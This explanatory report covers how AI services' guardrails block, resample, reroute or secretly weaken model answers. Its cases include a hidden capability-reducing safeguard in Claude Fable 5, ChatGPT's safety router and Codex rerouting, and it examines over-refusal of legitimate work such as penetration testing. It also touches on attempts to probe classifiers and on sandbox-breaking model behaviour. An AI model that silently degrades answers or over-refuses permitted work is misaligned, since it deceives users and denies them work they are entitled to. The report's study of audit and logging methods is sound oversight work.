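Resampling can deliver many more harmful responses than blocking when the check misses some of them. Suppose 99% of a model's answers to a prompt are harmful, and the check catches 95% of those and never flags a harmless one. With blocking, about 5% of responses are harmful, 1% are harmless and 94% are refusals. If the service instead resamples until an answer passes, there are no refusals, and 83% of the delivered answers are harmful (0.0495 / 0.0595). A service that resamples therefore needs to give up after a few attempts.

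**Redaction and rewriting** deliver text that the model did not produce. The probability of an edited answer is the total probability of all the original answers that the edit turns into it. If the model could have named either of two cards, redaction would turn both answers into the same text, "Card [NUMBER] was charged". Any log-probabilities the service returns would still be those of the original answer. In Databricks' system, a language model does the editing, so the wording also depends on that second model and its prompt.

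**Rerouting** mixes two models. If r(y) is the second model's probability for answer y, and P is the total probability of the first model's passing answers (here 0.8), then

q(y) = p(y) × pass(y) + (1 − P) × r(y),

where pass(y) is 1 if the first model's answer passes and 0 if it does not. For "It went through", this gives 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.58. The formula assumes that the second model starts afresh, which is not always the case. When a check interrupts Claude Fable 5 partway through an answer and the customer has enabled fallback, the text already sent stays and the second model continues from it, as Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*. Neither model alone has the resulting distribution.

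Served distributions can differ widely even when the model distribution is the same. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are one underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Requests that Fable's classifiers flag go to Opus 4.8 if they concern cybersecurity and to Opus 5 if they concern biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Approved organisations can use Mythos, which has fewer restrictions.

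Rerouting refused questions to another model can raise test scores substantially. The testing company Vals AI ran Fable 5 on the GPQA Diamond science questions, with Opus 4.8 answering whatever the safeguards refused. The score was 93.18%, but it fell to 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. So about 40% of the correct answers in the higher score came wholly or partly from Opus 4.8. The difference was much smaller on broader tests, where the overall index fell from 75.14% to 74.92%.

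Some guardrail actions also affect later responses. After Anthropic's apps switch a conversation to a weaker model, it stays on that model until the user changes it back. OpenAI can suspend access to its strongest models when suspicious activity passes a threshold, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*. If a business has not given each of its users a separate identifier, the suspension may cover the whole organisation. One user's harmless request can then fail because of what a colleague sent earlier, and a record of the failed request alone would not explain why.

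### How many interventions fall on harmless requests

If harmful requests are rare enough, most of the requests flagged by even an accurate check will be harmless. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 0.1% are harmful, and its check catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. The check will flag 950 harmful requests and 4,995 harmless ones.

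- Of the 1,000 harmful requests, it catches 950 and misses 50.
- Of the 999,000 harmless requests, it flags 4,995.

The check intervenes 5,945 times, and 4,995 of those interventions (84%) fall on harmless requests. The false-positive rate would have to drop to about 0.095% for half of the interventions to fall on harmful requests. Raising recall to 100% would lower the harmless share only to 83%.

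These assumptions are close to the figures for the 2025 system, which stopped 95% of jailbreak attempts and had a limit of 0.5 points on extra refusals in multi-turn chats. The 2026 system would intervene far less often, refusing 0.05% of traffic, or 500 requests per million. Its first stage would escalate about 55,000 per million, and more than 99% of those would go through.

The 0.05% is the share of all traffic, harmful or harmless, that the system would refuse. Anthropic calls it the refusal rate on harmless queries in its summary, but the paper does not give the number of flagged queries that were harmless. If nearly all traffic is harmless, the false-positive rate cannot be much above 0.05%, which is a tenth of the rate in the example. The share of interventions that affect harmless requests still depends on how common harmful requests are. The next table assumes a recall of 95%.

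| Harmful requests per million | Caught | Harmless requests among the 500 refused |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 98% |
| 100 | 95 | 81% |
| 250 | 237.5 | 53% |
| 500 | 475 | 5% |

A system that is nearly always wrong when it intervenes can therefore have the same refusal rate as one that is nearly always right. Telling them apart requires labeling a sample of the refused requests.

Published figures for newer models are harder to use. According to SC Media, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards blocked 100% of offensive cyber tasks in tests without evasion attempts. A filter that blocked every request would also score 100%, so the figure means little without a false-positive rate from the same settings. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Without Fable 5.1's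 block rate, readers cannot tell from these percentages how many users still run into a block.

A guardrail's false-positive rate also depends on the definition of "harmless". Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign, and intends Fable 5's classifiers to block the two most dangerous. One of those includes penetration testing, in which companies hire specialists to attack their own systems. Anthropic acknowledges that this is everyday professional work, but says it will block such requests until it has better ways to limit access to trusted people. Blocking a legitimate tester's request counts as a correct decision under the policy, even though the tester meant no harm. A false-positive rate measured against the policy will therefore understate how often the guardrail stops people with legitimate purposes.

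## Interventions that users were not told about

When a guardrail refuses a harmless request, the user sees the refusal and can complain. In the four cases below, from 2025 and 2026, users got altered answers with no notice in the product. Three of the changes were deliberate, one by Anthropic and two by OpenAI. The fourth was a fault in Anthropic's sampling software, which was no easier for users to recognise than a hidden policy.

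### Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's output to train another). In its launch post, the company promised to tell users whenever one of these classifiers passed a request to the less capable Opus 4.8. The system card, a 319-page document on the model's tests and safety measures, described a fourth safeguard that the post left out. This safeguard covered requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing AI chips.

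For these requests, Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay posted the day after the launch, reproduces the original passage. In it, Anthropic said it would weaken the answers through methods such as modifying the prompt, steering the model's activations, and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which typically trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the main ones unchanged. It wrote that the safeguard would "not be visible to the user".

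Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on a targeted organisation could still be large. If the affected organisations sent 0.1% of all traffic, the safeguard would weaken the responses to about 30% of their requests, compared with about 1% if they were heavy users and sent 3% of the traffic.

A reader quoted the passage in a Hacker News thread on the *System Card* within an hour of the link going up. The next day the software developer Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, credited Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to it. People learned of the safeguard because Anthropic had disclosed the policy, not because anyone had detected a weakened answer.

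Detecting such an intervention would have been very hard. Fable 5 was still the model answering, so a model name in the response would have been correct. Raw log-probabilities would not have revealed steering or fine-tuning. A published hash of the main weights would still have matched if the extra weights were in a separate file. Only Anthropic could have recorded which requests received weakened answers.

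Late on June 10, according to Understanding AI, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. The current version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) has a changelog entry for June 11 stating that the company had changed the safeguard and rewritten its description. What a user now learns about a flagged request depends on the product:

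| Where the request comes from | What happens to it | What the user or developer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps | The latest Opus model answers | A notice naming that model |
| Messages API, default setting | Anthropic blocks it | A refusal with a category for the reason |
| Messages API, with fallback switched on | A designated second model answers | A record of the fallback in the response |
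| Some other Claude interfaces | The latest Opus model answers, and the user cannot turn this off | An event in the session record |

The revised description omits the 0.03% estimate and the three methods. A section on the model's welfare still mentions that the first version modified Claude's capabilities at runtime and that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures. Anthropic reports that the version it launched did not increase signs of distress in the model. Neither description says how much worse the answers became.

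The original wording survives because Willison and other critics had quoted it at length. Their quotations match, which is good evidence that they are accurate. If Anthropic had published a hash of the June 9 file, anyone with a saved copy could have confirmed that it was genuine.

### The argument over visible and invisible safeguards

In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic explained why it originally chose a safeguard that users could not see. It said that visible safeguards take longer to build because they have to withstand people probing them. The company thought it could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives.

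The reasoning is that a notice lets people trying to get past a classifier see whether each attempt worked. To compensate, the provider has to make the classifier flag a wider range of requests, including more harmless ones. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, accepts this account of the trade-off but thinks Anthropic made the wrong choice. When Anthropic switched to the visible version, it warned that users would see more false positives while it improved the classifiers.

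Fable 5's visible classifiers affected many more people. Fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback, according to launch figures quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. This figure is not directly comparable with 0.03% of traffic, since one session can contain many requests. The visible classifiers also covered different subjects, and Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries at launch because it thought misuse could be catastrophic. The difference between the two figures therefore does not measure the downside of notifying users.

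Nathan Lambert, the AI researcher who writes Interconnects, argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without its user being told is "categorically misaligned". He accepted that Anthropic was entitled to restrict cybersecurity and biology openly, and asked why AI research did not get the same kind of classifier. The different treatment made him suspect that the company was protecting its market position. According to Goldman, Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while weakening it for others.

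Anthropic said the restriction was for safety and security. In the system card, it expressed concern about speeding up other developers who might lack adequate safeguards. Mint's *Anthropic apologises for hidden safeguards in Mythos-based Fable 5 model* reports that the company also wanted to stop foreign adversaries from getting ahead of the United States in frontier chips and language models. A visible refusal would also restrict the work, so these reasons don't explain the secrecy. The case for secrecy is that a hidden restriction can target requests more narrowly and is harder to probe.

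Secrecy also makes it difficult to check the claim that the targeting was narrow. The 0.03% estimate, like the refusal rates for Anthropic's other classifiers, does not show how much of the affected traffic came from people doing legitimate work outside the intended target. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that users' complaints about earlier classifiers had helped Anthropic make them more precise. Users cannot complain if they do not know that a classifier has flagged them, and outsiders might not notice if the company later widened the classifier's scope.

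A hidden safeguard can also cause trouble for people whose queries it never affects. The essay describes AI safety researchers who could not tell whether their work counted as frontier development, and so were reluctant to use Fable 5. As an illustration, thezvi suggests that a safeguard might affect 0.03% of queries and still leave people worrying about 3% of them. Any odd answer about machine learning could seem deliberate. Critics also feared that hidden weakening would interfere with academic benchmarking, according to Understanding AI. A researcher who got a low score could not tell whether the model had been deliberately weakened.

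One reader of the essay reported that, under the new, visible policy, the system switched them to Opus 4.8 while they were checking possibly incorrect mathematics in a machine-learning paper. They wrote that the work was good enough that they would not have noticed the switch without being told. This is one anecdote, but it suggests that even an experienced user may fail to detect a change to a much weaker model.

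Commenters disagreed about whether the secrecy would fool a well-funded foreign laboratory. One expected such a laboratory to work out the pattern within hours, leaving only ordinary users deceived. Another doubted this, because a laboratory that had never seen the model's full ability in AI research would have nothing to compare the model's answers with. Neither offered evidence. The essay also asks why Anthropic, if silent weakening is more robust, did not use it for cybersecurity, where misuse could be more dangerous. The company's statement did not address this.

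At its strongest, Anthropic's argument justifies not notifying the person who makes a request at the time they make it, but it does not justify withholding the record from everyone. An independent auditor could examine a sample of flagged requests without giving their senders any feedback. The essay ends with a response that Fable 5 generated about the policy. The response proposes notices for verified legitimate users and independent audits of what the interventions target. Such audits would still be useful with the visible fallback, which informs the affected user but gives outsiders no way to check how often the classifier is wrong.

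### ChatGPT's safety router

OpenAI had faced similar complaints in September 2025, when it began testing a router in ChatGPT that sent some messages to a stricter model. The company had announced the idea in a blog post that month as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then said the router also covered any "sensitive or emotional topics", according to The Decoder. The router chose a model separately for each message, and ChatGPT did not notify users when the model changed.

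Users found some of the details themselves, including a model called "gpt-5-chat-safety" and what appeared to be a second one, "gpt-5-a-t-mini", for requests that might involve something illegal. One user's technical review found that the router often redirected harmless personal messages, as well as questions about the chatbot's persona or awareness. Others reported similar results. Such tests can show that switches happened, but measuring how often the router misjudged messages across all of ChatGPT's users would require OpenAI's routing records.

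Turley said that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. This is a poor substitute for a record, because a model has no direct access to the router's decision and its answer is reliable only if OpenAI supplies that information, for example in the context. Users also have to suspect a switch before asking. Any complete record of the router's decisions would have been on OpenAI's servers.

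Switching models for a single message can also affect later answers, because the stricter model's reply becomes part of their context. An auditor would need to know which model wrote each earlier answer to explain a later one.

### GPT-5.3-Codex requests answered by GPT-5.2

On February 12, 2026, a subscriber to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, noticed that it had become much slower since the morning and felt different. The subscriber turned on detailed logging and found a completed response whose model field contained "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11" instead of the newer GPT-5.3-Codex they had expected. They posted the log line on Hacker News under the title *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026).

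OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page confirms that the company was rerouting requests this way. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its own risk framework. Automated classifiers looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic but gave no figure. It acknowledged that the system might flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

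The checks applied to accounts, although OpenAI planned to check individual requests instead in most cases. Users could regain access by verifying their identity through the Trusted Access programme. A commenter in the Hacker News thread later reported that the rerouting returned after verification.

OpenAI explained the policy publicly before all its products notified users of rerouting. When it wrote the page, only an early test version of Codex's command-line program displayed a notice, and the company promised to add the same notice to its other programs within days. Until then, users of those programs had to look for the model name in a log, as the subscriber did.

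The log line is the best evidence available to a user in any of the four cases, but it has weaknesses. Users had to trust OpenAI to report the model name accurately. OpenAI could not alter the subscriber's copy, but the copy had no digital signature, so readers could not rule out that the subscriber had edited it before posting. The post is credible mainly because OpenAI confirmed the practice. The model name was also useful only because OpenAI had substituted a different model. If OpenAI had instead weakened GPT-5.3-Codex with a steering vector, as Anthropic proposed to do with Fable 5, the model name would have been correct and the subscriber would not have detected the change.

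OpenAI later changed its approach. In a help page for GPT-5.6, OpenAI explains that Codex displays a message when a cybersecurity or biology request needs extra checks. If the response passes, it continues after a delay; if not, the user sees "This content can’t be shown". In some cases the user can instead choose to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model. OpenAI promises that Codex will not switch models silently "through this control". The promise covers only that control, so a user would still need an accurate model field to detect a switch made by another part of the service.

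### Anthropic's 2025 sampling fault

The fault that sometimes removed the most probable token began as a smaller problem, which Anthropic found in December 2024. Its software for Google's TPU chips occasionally dropped that token when the temperature was zero. The model computed probabilities in a 16-bit number format, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits to make them run faster. The numbers 0.400 and 0.401 round to the same value in the 16-bit format but stay distinct in the 32-bit format. Operations that should have identified the same token as most probable could therefore produce different results, and the software sometimes dropped that token. Engineers added a workaround.

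In late August 2025 they rewrote the sampling code to fix the cause and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a second bug in a fast method for finding the most probable tokens. The method was supposed to risk mistakes only among improbable tokens, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results. Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran before or after it and on whether debugging tools were on, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

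Users had been reporting worse answers since early August, when the separate routing fault began. A third bug occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. Because the three faults affected different models at different rates, the complaints did not point to a single cause. Anthropic confirmed the sampling fault in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on September 4, after about ten days. It reversed the change for Opus 3 on September 12, after noticing user reports that fitted the same bug. Engineers never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution.

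Anthropic kept a public incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), while it investigated. On September 9, the page listed two resolved bugs, one of which had affected some Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 requests from August 26 to September 5. Anthropic added Opus 3 to the affected models three days later. The full postmortem of September 17 describes three bugs, lists the effect on Sonnet 4 as possible but unconfirmed, and dates the deployment to August 25 in one place and August 26 in another. It gives percentages for the routing fault but not for the sampling fault. Anthropic seems to have been candid throughout, but its September 9 list of affected models was incomplete.

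On the same incident page, Anthropic denied ever intentionally degrading quality because of demand "or other factors". Outsiders could not test this denial. It also described only the company's practice at that time. The following June, the hidden safeguard in Fable 5 deliberately weakened answers.

A suitable log could have exposed the sampling fault much sooner. For each token, the service could have recorded the top candidate's probability under the declared settings and whether the sampler chose that candidate. If that probability averaged 0.637 over 10,000 tokens, a working sampler would choose the top candidate about 6,370 times. If the fault removed the top candidate at 5% of steps, the count would fall to about 6,050, more than six standard deviations lower. The probabilities would have to be taken from before the faulty step, or they would contain the same error. Engineers could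 make this comparison without reading any conversations, so the privacy rules that slowed Anthropic's investigation need not have prevented it.

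## What ordinary logs keep and why they are not proof

Companies design most records of model use for billing and debugging, not to show outsiders what changed an answer. A customer's program reads the response fields to decide what to do next, and an operator reads traces to find slow or broken steps. These records capture many blocked answers and switches between models, but rarely changes to token probabilities. Outsiders also have to trust whoever wrote the records.

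### What the caller receives

Every successful response from Anthropic's API includes a stop reason, a short code for why the text ended. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven. Most describe routine events, such as "end_turn" when Claude finishes and "max_tokens" when the answer reaches the caller's length limit. Only "refusal" marks a safety intervention, and no other code comes with further details.

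The refusal details are a category and an explanation. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the categories are cybersecurity, biology, developing competing AI models, extracting Claude's reasoning, and other harms. Both fields are empty if the refusal fits no category. The response does not include the classifier's score, its threshold or the version of the policy, so a customer whose prompt is refused in June and answered in September can't tell which of these changed.

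Software can easily miss a refusal. Anthropic returns it with status code 200, which means success, so a program that watches only for errors will not count it. Claude can also decline a request itself, without any classifier. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that this produces an ordinary text response, so someone has to read the text to know that Claude declined.

Anthropic gives more detail when a second model takes over. In its sample response, Claude Fable 5 processes 535 input tokens and produces no output before a classifier stops it, and Opus 4.8 then processes 412 and produces 264. A list of attempts includes both models, but the main token count covers only the second. When a classifier interrupts a streamed answer, a program can also save the wrong model name, because the opening event names the requested model and the second model's name arrives later. Without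 streaming, the caller receives only the token count of the first model's unfinished text, not the text itself.

If the customer has fallback enabled, Anthropic may send later requests in the same conversation straight to the second model for about an hour after a switch. These responses have no handoff marker because no model refused, so the caller has to look for the switch in the list of attempts. Customers have a reason to check that list because it also records what Anthropic bills for each attempt, but a mask or a logit bias doesn't add an attempt to it.

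Other companies use different codes. OpenAI returns the error "cyber_policy" when it suspends a customer's access for suspicious activity. For customers with a zero-data-retention agreement, which limits what OpenAI may store, it can return the same error because a single request looked suspicious. Those customers cannot tell from the code alone whether the current request or an earlier one caused the error. AWS's *MessageStopEvent* lists nine stop reasons for Amazon Bedrock, a service that runs models from several companies. Two, "guardrail_intervened" and "content_filtered", mark interventions.

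Software between the caller and the provider can also rename a code. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK AI Security Institute, reports Anthropic's "refusal" as "content_filter", according to the institute's *Fallbacks*. A researcher who combined Inspect's results with responses taken directly from Anthropic would find two names for the same event.

| What happened | What the caller receives | What the response omits |
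|---|---|---|
| A classifier stops Claude | "refusal", usually with a category | Score, threshold and policy version |
| Claude declines by itself | Ordinary text | Any marker of a refusal |
| A second Claude model takes over | The second model's name and a list of attempts | Without streaming, any text the first model had written |
| Databricks' gateway blocks an answer | Error 400 with the guardrail's name | The blocked text |
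| Databricks' gateway redacts an answer | The edited text, with status 200 | Any sign of the edit except the placeholder |
| A provider masks or biases tokens | A normal answer | Any sign of the change |

### What operators can record

An operator can keep much more than it returns to callers. Of the logs covered here, the fullest are available to companies that use Databricks' gateway and switch logging on. A usage table has one row for every request, but it records status 200 both for answers that passed unchanged and for answers that a check rewrote. To find a rewrite, the operator needs a second table, attached to the checking model. That table holds the exact text each check received, the checking model's full reply and the time. A shared request number links it to the customer's original request.

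The text sent to the checking model includes the policy prompt, so this log preserves the wording of the policy in force at the time. An auditor could resend the same text to the same model and compare the verdicts.

Auditors can still undercount blocked requests if they look at only one table. Databricks keeps a blocked answer in the main table in its original form, with its status changed to 400. But if an input check stops a request before it reaches the model, the request never enters that table. Suppose that out of 1,000 requests, input checks block 30 and output checks block 10. The main table has 970 rows, of which 10 are blocked, so the blocking rate appears to be about 1% instead of 4%.

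NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for adding checks to a model, can export traces through OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for recording how a request moves through software. A trace consists of spans, one for each step. NVIDIA's *Observability for NeMo Guardrails* says the toolkit produces no traces by default, and gives examples from a check that uses a model to test whether the user's message breaks company policy.

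The example trace for a message that passes contains the name of the check, a stop flag set to "false", the name of the checking model, and the number of tokens it read and wrote (197 and 3). For a blocked message, the flag is "true", the counts are 202 and 2, and the trace also lists the steps that followed, such as "refuse to respond". Neither trace contains the user's message, the checking model's answer, a score, or anything that identifies the policy's wording. If the operator rewrote the policy and kept its name, the only sign in such a trace would be a different token count, which also varies with the length of the user's message.

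The labels for the model name and token counts follow OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI. Shared labels let an auditor combine traces from several products, but they do not show whether the values are correct.

### Interventions that leave nothing

None of these response fields or example traces records a token mask, a logit bias, a steering vector or a change to a hidden prompt. A stop reason describes only how the answer ended, so if a provider forbids half the vocabulary at every step and the model finishes normally, the stop reason is still "end_turn". The model name would not reveal the change either, as with Fable 5's original hidden policy.

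Token counts can sometimes suggest an intervention. A hidden prompt makes the input longer, and an answer the provider discarded may appear as an extra attempt. But a mask or bias can change which tokens the model writes without changing how many, so the counts may not reveal it.

### Why fuller records are rare

Serving engines usually overwrite the raw logits in memory with the adjusted ones, so an engine that keeps the raw logits has to copy them first. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and 2 bytes per logit, the copy takes up 256 KB per generated token. A 500-token answer is only a few kilobytes of text, but its raw logits would take up 128 MB. A service that generates a million such answers a day would have to store another 128 TB every day, or twice that if it also kept the adjusted logits.

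A mask needs only one bit per vocabulary entry, or 16 KB per generated token, and an auditor can often rebuild it from the grammar and the text. The three most useful numbers are the delivered token's raw probability, its adjusted probability and the retained mass Z. Together they take 12 bytes per token at ordinary precision, or 6 KB for the whole answer. Size therefore explains why companies don't store every logit, but not why they omit these three numbers.

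Logging can compromise privacy, because a log of blocked answers can contain the information the check was meant to withhold. If a bank's output check blocks an answer containing a card number, Databricks' main table will still contain the number. Contracts can forbid such storage. For customers with zero-data-retention agreements, OpenAI adds checks on individual requests, probably because it can't review stored traffic later. An auditor who arrived a month later might have no text to rerun the checks on.

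Guardrail logs can also leak information that has nothing to do with the policy. LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a case dated March 18, 2026. LiteLLM logs whatever each custom guardrail returns, so if a guardrail returned the entire request instead of a short verdict, the log could include the request's headers, including API keys in plain text. The keys could then appear in spending records in the administrators' interface and in OpenTelemetry traces. LiteLLM rated the severity high and listed the duration as unknown. It fixed the bug in version 1.82.3 and told customers to replace any credentials that might have appeared in the logs.

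The bug affected only customers whose guardrails returned the full request, and it did not change any model's behaviour. But leaked API keys make logs less reliable as evidence. Services identify customers by their API keys, so anyone who copied a key from a trace could have sent requests that were logged under that customer's name.

**Secrecy.** The concern about helping attackers probe a classifier applies even more to scores, which would show whether each attempt had come closer to passing. Anthropic also charges for some refusals to discourage large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards. In three categories (biology, competing AI models and extracting Claude's reasoning), it charges even when the model has written nothing. It chose these categories because it had measured few false positives in them as of September 2026, but it gives no figures. A customer whose harmless request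 triggers one of these classifiers therefore pays for the refusal and gets no score to dispute it with. The provider could still store the scores for an auditor.

Often no single company has the whole record. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank that fine-tunes another company's model to answer mortgage questions. The bank's engineers set the prompt templates, generation settings and guardrail policies, and release the assistant to some customers. Months later, a customer complains that the assistant recommended an unsuitable mortgage.

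To investigate, the bank needs to know which model version, prompts and decoding settings were active at the time, who approved them, and whether anyone applied an emergency fix. According to Ojewale and colleagues, many organisations scatter this information across experiment trackers, configuration files, software deployment logs and email threads. Even if the bank kept all of this in one place, its records would not cover a mask or classifier that the model company applied on its own servers. The model company would have no record of how the bank's guardrail rewrote an answer before the customer saw it.

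The same settings can also have different effects on different platforms. Inspect can automatically retry a refused request on another Claude model, but only through Anthropic's API. On Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms, it ignores the setting and issues a warning. Without a record of the platform, a researcher might not be able to tell why one run contains refusals and another contains answers.

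Ojewale and colleagues propose a chronological ledger that records each change to a model, prompt or safety policy and who approved it. Shared identifiers would connect the entries of different companies. Ojewale and colleagues have published software that does some of this, and the ledger would make the bank's investigation much easier. But a record that a configuration was approved does not by itself prove that the server used it for a particular answer.

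The company that intervenes usually also writes the log. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* (2026) points out that whoever controls the servers can edit or replace ordinary application logs without anyone noticing. Its author is building a product that signs every action an AI agent takes and links each signature to the previous one. If someone changes an old entry, the chain fails verification.

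This works well against an agent or intruder that cannot reach the signing key. It is weaker against the company itself, which can rewrite the entries and sign a new chain if it holds the key and nobody outside has a copy of a recent signature. The chain also cannot reveal an event the company never logged.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require logs from systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including ones that score credit applications, filter job applications, price insurance or triage emergency calls. A general-purpose model does not become high-risk just because someone could use it for these tasks. According to Help Net Security, a company that builds a high-risk product on such a model takes on the duties. Under the Act, that company is the system's provider, even if a different company runs the model and applies the masks and filters. A general-purpose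 programming assistant would normally fall outside Article 12, so the article would probably not have required a record of Codex's rerouting.

A high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The logs have to serve three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification
- helping the system's provider monitor it after it goes on the market
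- helping deployers, the organisations that use the system, monitor how it operates

Article 19 requires the system's provider to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the deployer to do the same. The bank's customer complained "months later", so a company that kept logs only for the minimum period might already have deleted the ones it needed.

For most systems, including those that generate text, the Act does not specify what a log entry must contain. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from the German electrical engineering association, lists the minimum that those systems must record: when each use starts and ends, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

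Whether Article 12 covers decoding settings depends on how regulators read its three purposes. A company that loosened the output filter on a credit-scoring system could plausibly have to log the change, because the new setting might create a risk. The case for logging a mask or logit bias at every token is much weaker. If the company had applied the same bias since launch, it would have no modification to record, although the bias might still matter for monitoring.

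Article 12 doesn't require tamper-proof logs either, so a company could keep an editable log and still meet its wording. Such a log can still have some value as evidence, because courts and regulators can weigh an imperfect record against other evidence. Help Net Security, in an article whose author has a product to sell, goes too far in arguing that a log has no such value if its owner could have altered it silently and can't show otherwise.

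None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026, a few days before they were due to start for many high-risk systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Logging duties start |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and insurance pricing | December 2, 2027 |
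| AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts | August 2, 2028 |

A system already on the market by the relevant date falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. A company that changed only a filter threshold or a sampling setting might argue that the design was still the same. If regulators agreed, companies could keep changing the outputs of some older systems without bringing those systems under Article 12.

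### What the logging standards add

Two technical standards in preparation could fill in details that the Act leaves open. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1 is a European one. The international committee put its draft to a vote between November 2025 and February 2026, and Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that it had reached the final-draft stage. The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went to national standards bodies for comment in May. Neither standard was final in June. The European standard matters more for compliance because, Smith expects, companies that follow it will be legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act. The duties will begin on the new fixed dates even if the standards are late.

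VDE summarised the international draft in December 2025, before the vote closed, so the final text may differ. In that version, routine operation, automated monitoring and intervention by a person each trigger logging. The draft calls for timestamps, component identifiers and detailed information about errors, including error codes, severity, failed operations, retries, fallbacks and whether the system notified the user. It includes a sample data structure but does not require a fixed format.

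A timeout in a guardrail would fit these fields easily, and a switch to another model might count as a fallback. A mask that works as intended is harder to fit because nothing has failed. A company could log it as routine operation, but the fields in VDE's summary don't include the retained mass, the size of a logit bias or a classifier's threshold. So two companies could follow the draft and keep very different records of the same intervention.

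The draft's protections for stored logs mostly concern security and access. It calls for persistent storage and backups of legally required logs, and for rules on who may read, write or delete them. Third parties may receive logs only if they have permission and can keep them secure. These rules protect personal data and make accidental loss less likely, but the operator can still let its own staff change or delete an entry.

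## What outsiders can establish by testing outputs or re-running the model

Operators can edit their own logs, so outsiders need other evidence. They can send prompts to the service and study the answers, or run the same model themselves and compare the results. Studying the answers alone can reveal a fairly large change in the service's output distribution, but not its cause. Re-running the model can detect much smaller changes, but it requires the weights and other information that many commercial providers keep secret.

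### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the problem as a comparison of two samples. The auditor collects answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether both sets could have come from one distribution.

Their test measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same token. It averages this count over pairs of answers to the same prompt, then combines the averages into a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

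MMD = average within the trusted sample + average within the service's sample − 2 × average between the samples

If the two distributions are identical, all three averages should be about equal and the MMD should be close to zero. For one-token answers, the MMD is the sum of the squared differences between the token probabilities. In the four-token customer-service example, banning "look up order" gives an MMD of 0.594, while adding 0.1 to the logit of "escalate" gives 0.0005. The auditor repeatedly draws both samples from the trusted copy and recalculates the MMD to find out how large it can be by chance.

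In simulations, Gao and colleagues ran the test with 25 prompts, an average of ten answers per prompt and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Its median power (the probability of detecting a real change) was 77.4%. The changes included quantization (storing the model's numbers at lower precision) and a green-list watermark that added 2.5 to the logits of favoured tokens. Of these changes, the watermark is the most similar to guided decoding, and the test detected it well. The test was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit arithmetic.

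Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints that served Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven produced outputs with a different distribution from those of the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Each audit cost less than $1. Only two of the nine providers had disclosed an optimisation that would alter the distribution. Liang, a co-author, also co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. Gao and colleagues disclose this connection and state that no provider saw the research before its release.

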